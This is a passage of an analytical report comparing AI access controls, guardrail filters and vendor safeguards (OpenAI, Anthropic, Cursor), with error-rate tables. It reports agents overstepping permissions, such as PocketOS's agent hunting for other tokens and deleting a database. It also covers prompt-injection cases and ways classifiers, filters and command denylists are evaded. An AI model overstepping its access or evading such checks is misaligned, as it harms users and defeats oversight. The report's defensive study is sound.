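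It is hard to say whether failure rates have fallen, because the February and October figures can't be compared. Most of the February requests were deliberate attacks, while most of the October tasks were ordinary errands. GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 69% of its runs with a neutral prompt in February, and GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in between 14% and 19% of its runs in October, depending on the agent software. Nobody seems to have rerun the February test on the later models. They might well do better on it, but a model that oversteps in one run in ten is still far too unreliable to serve as an access control.

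Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the agent software and the type of task. It may still partly reflect the agents' general caution rather than the effect of asking. The simulated user also always answered and always refused improper proposals, whereas real users get tired of approving things.

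### Could a good enough model replace the rule?

Permission tables also produce bad decisions. A table may deny access to a daughter who manages her father's appointments, or to a doctor covering for a colleague, and when people complain, administrators often give everyone more access than they need. *LLMAC* (2026) proposes using a language model as a single layer for access decisions. The model would consider a person's role, the circumstances and the owner's wishes together, and explain each decision. A sufficiently capable model might well handle the daughter's case better than a table that has no entry for her.

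In the earlier example, the clinic's assistant receives 600 requests a month that point to the wrong file. If the clinic is willing to accept one wrongful disclosure in ten years, the assistant can miss only one in 72,000 of these requests, or about 0.0014%. The highest recall that Klisura and colleagues report in any test is 0.948, a miss rate of 5.2%, which is more than 3,700 times too high. Their models were small and are now old, and current ones would surely do better.

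The clinic would still have to prove that its model was good enough. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* independent test cases, the clinic can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. It would therefore need about 216,000 realistic test requests with no wrongful disclosures. Even then, the result would not extend to attackers, who look for requests that the test left out. The model would also have to avoid refusing too often. If it wrongly turned away 1% of the clinic's other conversations, about 20 patients a day would be unable to see their own records.

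The decisions would also have to be consistent. Adding a few sentences to the system prompt raised the share of GPT-5.2 runs without a forbidden call from 16% to 73%. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs with one company's agent software and 18.9% with another's. A test result therefore applies only to the model, prompt and software tested. The clinic would have to repeat its test of 216,000 requests whenever it edited the prompt or the vendor replaced the model.

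An auditor can query a permission table once to find out who can read a particular file. With a model, the auditor would have to test every user with many different phrasings, and would still have only a sample of the model's decisions. The explanations that *LLMAC* promises would be useful to someone who has just been refused access but, like the PocketOS agent's confession, they don't establish what produced the decision.

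Even a model with perfect judgement needs to know who is asking. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a test in which the system prompt lists the authorised users and tells the model always to verify a user's identity and role. The model can't verify either from the conversation alone, so it would need a login system, which is already part of an access control.

Organisations can still let models make decisions where mistakes do little harm. When choosing which meeting notes to include in a summary for a colleague who is allowed to read all of them, a model that is wrong 1% of the time will probably do better than any rule somebody would bother to write. For patient records, combining a model with fixed rules makes more sense. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of recent research, points out that context can inform a decision without itself granting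 authority. The clinic's table would set the outer limit, and the model could be stricter within it, for instance by asking a doctor for a reason before opening the file of a colleague's patient. If the model is too strict, the doctor loses some time, and if it is too lenient, the doctor still sees only what the table allows. The daughter needs an entry in the table, which the model could recommend but a member of staff would have to add.

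## What vendors' guardrail filters catch and miss

Cloud companies that rent out AI models usually offer guardrail filters too, and a deployer who doesn't trust a model to protect data may use one. The filters stop much harmful text, but they rarely have the information needed to stop a polite request from someone who lacks permission.

### From text to score to block

Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, for example, is a filter service that checks text an application sends it, either the user's message or the model's reply. According to *Bedrock Guardrails*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, the service can check for harmful content, topics the customer has forbidden, personal data and listed words, and it works with any model. AI Radar's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes a newer interface that returns scores between 0 and 1 and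 lets the customer set the threshold. A customer who sets it at 0.5 would block a message that scores 0.6 for violence, while one who sets it at 0.7 would allow the same message.

An employee might ask the company's HR chatbot what a colleague earns. The message contains no violence, abuse or attempt to manipulate the model, so it should score close to zero in every filter category. A threshold low enough to catch it would block almost every other message too.

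The other checks are not much better. A personal-data check might detect a name and a bank account number in the reply, but, as with the clinic's blood tests, the text is the same whether or not the reader is entitled to see it. Blocking the topic of salaries would also stop employees from asking about their own pay, unless the application looked up each user's role. In that case, it could withhold the record instead.

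### Three cloud platforms in 2025

The best-known comparison of cloud vendors' filters is Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, which covers three major platforms without naming them. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. It finished testing before 10 March 2025, so the filters have probably changed since.

The researchers used 1,000 harmless prompts, including general-knowledge questions, maths problems and requests to review code. They also used 123 jailbreaks, which are messages designed to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. They turned on every relevant filter at its strictest setting and ran the same model on all three platforms. For the last column of the table, they switched off the input filters to see what the model and the output filter would let through by themselves.

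| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter (of 1,000) | Jailbreaks blocked by the input filter (of 123) | Jailbreaks that produced harmful text with the input filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 112 | 1 |
| 3 | 131 | 114 | 6 |

Platform 3 caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 and blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Platform 1 missed 58 jailbreaks by these counts, although Unit 42's text gives the number as 51.

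With the input filters off, the model refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks, or 89%. The three vendors' output filters stopped 9, 13 and 8 of the remaining 14. So a deployer who tests a complete product and gets few harmful replies may be crediting the filter for refusals that came from the model, and could see more harmful replies after switching to a model that refuses less. The 89% may overstate how well the model would resist unfamiliar jailbreaks, because Unit 42 took the jailbreaks from a public test set, which the model's developer could have used in training.

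False alarms add up quickly in ordinary use. If the clinic's 2,000 daily conversations set off the filters as often as the harmless test prompts did, Platform 2 would block 12 a day and Platform 3 would block 262. Platform 3 would probably block fewer than that at the clinic, since 95 of its 131 false alarms in the test were maths questions. If two of the 2,000 conversations were real attacks, Platform 2 would probably catch both, but about six in seven of the conversations it blocked would still be harmless.

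### Error rates in 2026

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the researchers works for a filter vendor. One test used 1,100 plainly harmful requests and 300 plainly harmless ones. The table shows the results for six filters.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 94.9% | 0.0% |
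| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 74.1% | 2.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| Microsoft Azure's text filter | 52.9% | 1.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% |

The Azure figure comes from a single run, and the researchers call it indicative. They didn't test Amazon's or Google's cloud filters, so the results can't show whether Unit 42's three platforms have improved. Filters sold for much the same purpose still differed widely in the results. Detection also depends on how the deployer sets the filter. Qwen3Guard has a middle category for controversial requests, and its detection rate falls from 94.9% to 82.3% if the deployer lets those through.

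The filters handled jailbreaks less well than prompt injection. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but also blocked 81.9% of harmless requests disguised in the same way, so it seems to react more to the disguise than to the request. On prompt injection, a filter called PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks and wrongly blocked only 0.3% of harmless inputs.

Other tests of the same filters give very different figures. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a Microsoft study, found that Qwen3Guard 8B missed 46% of what it should have flagged, averaged over 13 datasets, compared with about 5% in the table above. Several of those datasets consist of prompt injections or attempts to extract information, which a filter for harmful content may not recognise. False alarm rates also vary widely. WildGuard, an open filter model, wrongly blocked 0.3% of harmless requests in the test by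 Waibl and colleagues but 13.1% in *Safety-Flag* (2026). In *TRACE* (2026), PolyGuard-8B was among the best balanced of 18 filters, but it missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and blocked 9.1% of safe ones. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline requests, which probably explains some of the gap. Real users send many such requests, so a deployer should expect more errors than the table shows.

None of these tests appears to include the salary question. The privacy category that Waibl and colleagues used contains requests such as how to secretly obtain someone's browsing history, which would be wrong no matter who asked. A filter could score 100% on such a test and still let any employee look up anyone's salary.

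### The Copilot fault

Access rules can also fail, as Microsoft's customers found in early 2026. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a person's emails and files. A company can put a confidentiality label on an email and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that keeps Copilot from processing it. This is a real access control, although it restricts a program rather than a person. Ordinary software is supposed to exclude the labelled email before the model reads anything.

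A fault in that software let Copilot's "work tab" chat summarise labelled emails anyway. It affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that inboxes were unaffected. However, a sent reply often contains the message it answers, so some incoming mail was presumably exposed too.

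The Copilot fault is usually dated to 21 January, when someone noticed it, but it may have existed earlier. Telkom University's *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* says customers reported it that day and Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February, according to *microsoft says bug causes copilot to summarize confidential emails*. Accounts from around 18 February disagree about whether the fix had reached everyone. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Bypasses DLP Policies, Summarizes Confidential Emails Since January* (2026) notes that Microsoft had not disclosed how many users were affected.

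Microsoft's defence was that nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). That is plausible, since people can normally read their own sent mail. But the defence is about people's permissions, and the rule that failed was about Copilot's. A law firm might have promised a client that no AI system would process certain papers. The fault would have broken that promise even if only the client's own lawyer read the summary.

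### Repairing a rule and repairing a filter

While it was active, the Copilot fault was probably worse than a typical filter's misses. A filter that misses 10% of harmful messages still stops the rest, but the broken rule seems to have left labelled emails in two folders with no protection from Copilot. The fault also lasted at least two weeks after customers noticed it.

The fault was easy to test for, however. An administrator could put a confidential label on a draft and ask Copilot to summarise it. If Copilot produced a summary, the rule was broken. The same test would show whether the fix had arrived. The administrator would need to repeat it in every folder, because a test in the inbox would have passed even while the fault existed. The website of WFMD, a local radio station, sensibly advises companies to test their labels, confirm that the fix has reached their own systems, and search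 the audit logs for labelled emails that Copilot processed.

A filter's misses take longer to deal with. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor maintained a filter it deployed on 30 March 2026. From April to June, a monitoring system looked for threats that had got through. Sangfor's researchers chose six kinds, three new ways of disguising a request and three harmful subjects the filter didn't yet cover, and retrained the filter on each in turn. This is a reasonable way to maintain a filter, but retraining can only make a miss less likely. It may also change decisions that were right before, so the deployer has to test old cases as well as new ones.

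A filter's mistakes are hard to find because, as Faulkner and colleagues point out, privacy rules often prevent its operator from reading what customers write. The operator can count the blocks but can't tell which were correct. The researchers tried using a second model to predict when the filter was wrong. For Qwen3Guard, one of the best versions of the second model found 62% of the wrong decisions, and 57% of the decisions it flagged were wrong. That would help an operator decide what to investigate, but not whether a particular message should have got through.

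Even a guardrail that passes a retest may later perform differently. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) had language models judge whether proposed agent actions were dangerous. A model recorded as Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 6 of 379 harmless actions in one round and 76 in another, after Yang changed the instructions and how the cases were delivered. In a separate round, Yang requested Claude Opus 5 but received answers from Claude Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was a log field that records which model answered. A deployer who doesn't keep such a log could test one model and unknowingly rely on another.

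### Work that permissions can't do

The clinic's assistant needs permission to send email because it sends patients their appointment reminders. The clinic can limit it to addresses on file and cap the number of messages per hour. These access controls would still let a mistaken or manipulated assistant send a patient an abusive message or a link to a fake payment page, because it is allowed to email that patient. Stopping such messages requires examining their text, and a filter may well recognise abuse or a suspicious link.

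A guardrail filter would be less useful against a wrong dose in an otherwise normal message. The wording doesn't show whether 5 or 50 milligrams is correct, so a clinic would need a nurse to read the message or software to compare it with the prescription.

There is decent evidence that filters are worth having for the problems they can recognise. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) found that nearly every jailbreak technique tested could be detected by at least one filter, and argues that earlier studies may have exaggerated how often jailbreaks succeed in practice. But "at least one" is a generous standard, because a deployer with a single filter may not have the one that detects a given technique, and running them all combines their false alarms.

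Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) compares filters to web application firewalls, which screen traffic to a website for known attacks. These firewalls can help protect an application with flaws that nobody can properly fix, but they don't make it secure. Red Hat also notes that a filter has to answer quickly, so it is usually a smaller model than the one it protects and may fail to decode a disguised message that the main model understands. Results from Waibl and colleagues partly support this. Large general-purpose models had a higher median detection rate than dedicated filters on three of four jailbreak datasets, but the filters matched them on plainly harmful requests.

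### Whether layers fail together

Deployers often combine several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. In *Gandalf the Red* (2025), each of the three defences caught some attacks that the other two missed, so the combination caught more than any one of them alone. A second safeguard adds less if it misses the same attacks as the first.

If one check misses a fraction *p*₁ of bad actions and another misses *p*₂, the fraction that gets past both is

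*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If the checks fail independently, *ρ* is zero and the miss rates simply multiply. The more their misses coincide, the larger the second term becomes.

Yang tested two kinds of check on 560 agent actions that should be blocked. The first used ordinary software to compare the text of each action with 174 fixed patterns. The second used language models as judges.

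| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Together, the two models let through almost five times as many actions as they would have if their misses were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Choosing models from different companies didn't clearly help. A DeepSeek model's misses overlapped with those of OpenAI and Anthropic models about as much as the Anthropic models' misses overlapped with each other.

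The good result for fixed patterns needs more caution. Yang had developed the patterns partly on the same cases, and they missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set from a field they weren't written for. On another team's collection, the patterns and the models shared many more of their misses. No one tried to evade the checks, though an attacker who knew the patterns could write an action that matched none of them. Yang concludes only that the test detected no correlation between the patterns' misses and the models' misses, which doesn't show that they fail independently.

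In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, against an attacker that adapted to each defence. The attacker tried to extract harmful answers to 100 requests and succeeded 74% of the time when there were no safeguards. A filter model alone cut this to 3%. Adding the other six safeguards brought it to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

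Without the filter model, the remaining six together let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. But a deployer who had tested each one separately, and counted only the requests that got past all six, would have expected 47%. The filter model's own rate rose from 3% to 19% under a second kind of attack, which used about a thirtieth of the search effort.

It is less clear why the safeguards failed on the same requests. Two runs of the attack on the unprotected model also succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, which explains much of the overlap even if the safeguards share no blind spot. A deployer still can't multiply their miss rates to estimate how often all of them would fail.

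Stacking safeguards also increased the number of harmless requests refused. The unprotected model refused 8 of 100 harmless requests, the filter model alone raised this to 26, and the full stack refused 83. Of those 83, 23 were requests that no safeguard had refused on its own. These extra refusals came from combining safeguards that change the prompt or the way the model answers. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, because the researchers paired these harmless requests with the harmful ones, so many look suspicious. Both models in the study are also old and small, but testing the assembled system on harmless requests as well as attacks is probably still worthwhile with newer models.

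Neither study tested a filter together with a real permission check. That pair is likely to do better than two filters, because a phrasing that gets past the filter doesn't help an attacker get past the permission check.

The two can still fail together if someone opens a route around both, such as the unchecked search tool that would defeat the clinic's design B. Each would still work on the requests it receives, so testing either one alone would not reveal the gap.

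## What vendors say they enforce

A deployer can test a permission check, but usually has to learn from the vendor which of a product's protections are permission checks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor all acknowledge in their documents that text can mislead a model, and all three offer settings that ordinary software enforces. They also offer modes in which one model approves another model's actions, and these are the easiest to mistake for permission checks.

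### Prompt injection and Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. Its agent can click, type and use any site where the user is logged in. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". The second statement is true of the model, but the software around it can provide such guarantees. For example, a mail program can be built to send nothing without the user's approval.

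OpenAI's main response was to train a second model to attack the agent. The attacking model proposes text, a simulator runs the agent on it, and the attacker uses the record of the agent's reasoning and actions to improve its next attempt. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked. In one successful attack, an email in the user's inbox led the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. The training presumably makes such attacks less likely to succeed, but OpenAI gave no success rate in the post for the agent before or after training.

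OpenAI also wrote that agents "are designed to ask for your confirmation" before actions such as sending an email. It didn't say whether the browser enforces this or the model is only trained to ask, or whether the agent asked before it sent the resignation letter. If the model is only trained to ask, a prompt injection might stop it from asking.

OpenAI hopes that people will come to trust the agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Employers limit the access of colleagues like that too, and OpenAI's practical advice takes a similar approach. It recommends using the agent logged out whenever the task doesn't need the user's accounts.

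On 13 February 2026 OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), "deterministically disables" certain tools that an attacker could use to send data out of a conversation. For example, ChatGPT can then browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. A prompt injection may still cause the model to try to send a patient's record to a stranger's website, but the browsing tool can't deliver it. Where OpenAI can't give a strong guarantee, it turns some features off.

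This guarantee covers only the routes for data to leave that Lockdown Mode closes. Administrators choose which connected apps remain available and which actions people can take in them, so data could still leave a clinic that allows an email app to send messages. Lockdown Mode also doesn't control who may read which records. If the clinic's assistant fetched the wrong patient's history, the mode wouldn't hide it from the patient who had asked.

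When OpenAI extended the mode to personal accounts in June, it described the mode as "stricter product guardrails", where "guardrails" means an enforced boundary.

In the February announcement, OpenAI also introduced an "Elevated Risk" label for some features with risks that the industry's protections don't yet fully address. One is network access for Codex, where the settings screen also lets developers list the web domains the agent may contact. The list restricts the agent's access, but the label is only a warning to the person who turns the feature on. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it decides that security advances have "sufficiently mitigated" the risk for general use, but it set no threshold in the announcement. A label could therefore disappear because software now blocks the attack or because a better-trained model usually resists it, and the deployer would see the same screen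 either way.

### Which rules Claude Code enforces

Anthropic separates rules from instructions more clearly in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. In a version from about autumn 2026, Anthropic states that permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", meaning by the program that receives the model's tool calls and carries them out. Developers can also write instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md, a file of project guidance that the model reads. These influence what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows.

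A rule can allow an action, require the user's approval or deny it. The program checks denials first, then approval requirements, then permissions, and stops at the first match, so a narrow permission can't make an exception to a broad denial. If a rule denies a whole tool, the program removes that tool from what the model can see. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* confirms that denials apply in every mode, including the one that skips ordinary approval requests. A user can't switch modes by asking Claude in the chat, because the model doesn't control the setting.

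A rule against one particular command is weaker. It matches only the text of the command, so a developer or a model can often start the same software with different text. Anthropic says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". It recommends the sandbox for limits that don't depend on wording. In the sandbox, the operating system restricts which files and network addresses a command can reach.

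The sandbox also has a gap, according to a University of Vermont guide updated on 31 August 2026. The operating system's limits apply to commands and the programs they start, but not to Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, which only the permission rules restrict. To keep an agent from reading a file that contains a token, as PocketOS needed to, a deployer has to restrict both the commands and the tool. Users can't undo a denial that an administrator has set centrally, but they can widen what sandboxed commands may read.

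Anthropic's wording can also mislead readers into thinking that a person always decides whether Claude Code may delete critical folders. Anthropic lists such deletions among the actions that Claude Code doesn't "auto-approve" in any mode, but in auto mode a second model reviews them and can approve them. Anthropic evidently uses "auto-approve" to mean approval without review by either a person or a model.

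### Approval by a second model

By default, Claude Code originally asked the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these requests and said that many stop paying close attention. Auto mode passes most of these decisions to a classifier, a second model that judges each potentially harmful action before the program runs it. The program blocks any action the classifier rejects, so the agent can't simply ignore the classifier. But the classifier's decision is still a prediction, so auto mode is a guardrail filter for actions.

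Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent's explanations therefore can't lead it to approve an action, and text planted in a web page can't reach it directly. A quick first stage tends towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first has flagged.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
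|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the product usable by removing about 95% of the false alarms, but it lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is about nine of the 52 actions, and with a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number" and advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

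In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to clean up some work hasn't necessarily authorised it to overwrite shared code. An access control would only check whether the agent's account is allowed to overwrite that code.

Auto mode is meant to stop behaviours such as an agent searching for other tokens after a login error, much as PocketOS's agent did a month later. PocketOS was using Cursor, so Anthropic's classifier did not screen the search.

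### Comparing the classifier with people

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic reports the totals and the number of disagreements, and the other figures in this table are calculated from them by subtraction.

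| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught far more commands than these testers did. Adding their review to auto mode would have achieved almost nothing, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed (about 5%). They rejected 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (about 15%), so the two checks tended to miss the same commands.

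The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so an engineer guarding a company's live database would probably be more careful. Repetition also made the testers less careful. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, even though people in its own experiment approved most dangerous commands. The advice may still work if such reviews are rare enough that people read what they are asked to approve. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, although many of the rejected plans may have been unwelcome rather than dangerous. It would be safer to give the agent no credentials for the production system.

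Anthropic's figures from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own modes and may have been doing different work in each, and a model did the grading. Because the figures cover only flagged sessions, they don't show how often either mode leads to harm in ordinary use.

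Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety problems, attacked auto mode for two weeks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the successful attacks, and Apollo then tested it again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed but began to miss about 2% of those it had caught. If it originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, that gives

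0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 ≈ 7.8%,

so most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. Anthropic warns that the 7% comes from deliberately malicious tests and isn't the miss rate in ordinary work.

The company also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode. By the rule used earlier for the clinic's test, zero successes across 72 separate scenarios puts the true success rate below about 4%. Counting all 720 attempts would lower that limit to about 0.4%, but ten runs of one scenario aren't independent. Most of the resistance came from the models rather than from auto mode, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded when the models ran without it.

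In the same test, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access. Anthropic paid for the comparison and notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. The test also left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, so these aren't failure rates for the complete products.

Some of auto mode's features sound more absolute than they are. Anthropic calls actions "hard denies" if the classifier is designed never to approve them, even with the user's permission. One example is sending a company's code or secrets to an outside address. But the classifier still has to recognise the action as a leak, and in March it missed 5.7% of invented leaks. Anthropic has since given it more information about where data is going, which should help. A network rule that blocks unknown addresses wouldn't need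 to identify the action as a leak.

Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", but many users now get it by default. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most other Claude apps on the same plans. According to the documentation, Claude Code sessions on an Enterprise plan or paid for through an API key still start with manual approval. A deployer whose staff have both kinds of account could therefore have people approving actions on some machines and a model approving them on others.

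### Cursor's "hard boundaries"

Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls*, the August 2026 page that calls written rules suggestions, makes a similar distinction. Cursor promises security controls that "block dangerous operations regardless of what the LLM suggests" and contrasts them with "steering", which improves the model's behaviour but does not guarantee it. Cursor also says the safety systems of model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, "are not security boundaries", because people can bypass or trick them.

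The page is less reliable about which group each of Cursor's own features belongs in. Under the heading for controls that enforce hard boundaries, Cursor describes Auto-review, in which a model decides whether to run an action, and the allowlist, a list of commands that run without approval. Cursor then says the allowlist is "best-effort, not a security boundary".

The page also gives two defaults for terminal commands. In one paragraph, Cursor requires the user's approval for every command and presents this as protection against destructive commands, such as dropping a database. In another, the default is Auto-review, which runs some commands without asking the user. A deployer who reads only the first paragraph would expect a person to see every command.

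Cursor's descriptions of its ignore file also conflict. *Agent Security* tells users to list files there to "block agent access". *LLM Safety and Controls* warns that agents may find other ways to reach those files and recommends file permissions or encryption for real security. The second description is safer to rely on because the operating system can enforce file permissions whichever tool the agent uses.

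Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* sorts the features more consistently. It classes Auto-review, allowlists and the ignore file as best-effort, and approvals, sandboxing and hooks as deterministic. A hook is a customer's own script that Cursor runs before or after an agent's action, and it can block the action. But "deterministic" only means that the same input always gives the same result. One of Cursor's sample hooks looks for a particular word in a command. Like Anthropic's command rules, it would always miss a dangerous command that didn't contain the word.

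According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, when the sandbox blocks a command in Auto-review, the agent can retry it outside the sandbox, and the classifier reviews the retry. The operating system enforces the sandbox, but a model can then decide whether the command has to stay inside it. *Run Modes* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the classifier, with Claude Haiku as a fallback. Both are small, inexpensive models.

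Cursor's classifier can read files on the user's machine, such as a script a command is about to run. That gives it evidence Anthropic's classifier doesn't have, but also exposes it to text an attacker may have written. It is hard to say which design works better, because Cursor gives no miss rate in *Run Modes*.

Users adjust Auto-review through a file called permissions.json. Despite the name, the relevant entries are instructions in English, such as one to send every command for Amazon's cloud for approval first. They work like a system prompt for Auto-review's classifier, and Cursor says they describe actions it should "lean toward" allowing or blocking.

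Other protections require approval even when a mode would otherwise run the action. For example, File-Deletion Protection stops the agent from deleting files automatically. This may well protect a user's documents, but PocketOS lost its database through a request to its hosting company, not through the deletion of a file on the developer's machine.

Cursor has made its warnings more explicit but not always more prominent. *Cursor Docs* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to the documentation, records that by 23 June Cursor had revised several pages to clarify that allowlists and the classifier are not hard security boundaries. A summer copy of Cursor's *Run Modes* has the heading "Auto-review is not a security boundary". A copy made in October or later lacks that heading but still includes the warning beneath it that the classifier can make mistakes. Cursor may have removed the heading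 in ordinary editing, but it was the sentence a busy administrator was most likely to see.

### The denylist Cursor withdrew

Until July 2025, Cursor also offered a denylist of commands that the agent could not run without approval. The security company Backslash Security reported that simple changes to a command were enough to bypass it, and called the feature "pretty much useless". Like Anthropic's command rules, the denylist matched the text of commands, and nobody could list every text that would have the same effect as a blocked command.

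Cursor replaced the denylist with allowlists in version 1.3, according to AlternativeTo's *Cursor 1.3 adds agent terminal sharing, faster edits, and enterprise controls*. Backslash says its findings led to the denylist's removal. Most of the people who relied on the list may have missed Cursor's announcement. One user, already on version 1.3, reported on Cursor's forum that the agent had run commands without permission and deleted a file. In reply, positron mentioned that the "denylist is being deprecated" (*Executes commands without permission*).

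An allowlist starts from "no access", as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, so it was the better design. It can still fail if the software checks commands incorrectly. NIST's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes such a fault in Cursor before version 1.3. The software didn't check every part of a command against the list, so an attacker could get unlisted commands to run without approval. By default, Cursor asked the user to approve every command, so only users who had switched to an allowlist were at risk.

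### When a bypass counts as a flaw

The NIST entry classifies the allowlist's failure as a vulnerability, but Cursor did not consider the allowlist a security control in its 2025 security documentation. By that reasoning, no boundary had failed, because the boundary was manual approval, which the affected users had turned off for speed.

The argument for calling it a vulnerability is that these users had relied on a list of approved commands and could reasonably expect it to block any others. A disclaimer on a documentation page doesn't change what the setting appears to do. Cursor's actions support this view more than its documentation does, since it closed the gap in version 1.3. Unlike a warning that a feature is "best-effort", a vulnerability entry also gives the affected versions, so an administrator can check whether the company's copies need updating.

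Vendors have a fair reason to resist extending this to every successful prompt injection. If prompt injection can't be fully solved, another text will always work, and no version will be completely fixed. OpenAI responds to new attacks on Atlas by training against them and changing the surrounding safeguards. That is probably the best it can do for the model itself, but a deployer can't confirm the repair just by comparing version numbers. When an injection leads to a leak or a deletion, however, the agent usually also had a permission it didn't need, which someone can remove.

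Microsoft issued an advisory and a fix for the Copilot fault of early 2026, although it maintained that nobody had seen information they weren't authorised to see. The rule that failed was in ordinary software, so the correct behaviour was clear.

Anthropic avoids some of these arguments by stating the limits of its command rules in advance, including that a differently written command can get past them. If a command got past a denial of the whole tool, Anthropic would find it much harder to call that a limitation, because it promises that denials apply in every mode. OpenAI has made a similar commitment by calling Lockdown Mode deterministic. Cursor promises in *Agent Security* to acknowledge vulnerability reports within five business days, but doesn't say there what counts as a vulnerability.

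In the table below, "not applicable" marks controls in ordinary software, which can have bugs but have no miss rate like a classifier's. "Presumably" marks an inference from what the vendor promises.

| Vendor | Safeguard | Enforced outside the model? | Failure rate published? | Bypass treated as a flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Atlas agent's trained resistance to prompt injection | No | Not in the December 2025 post | As a target for further training |
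| OpenAI | Lockdown Mode | Yes, for the features it restricts | Not applicable | Presumably |
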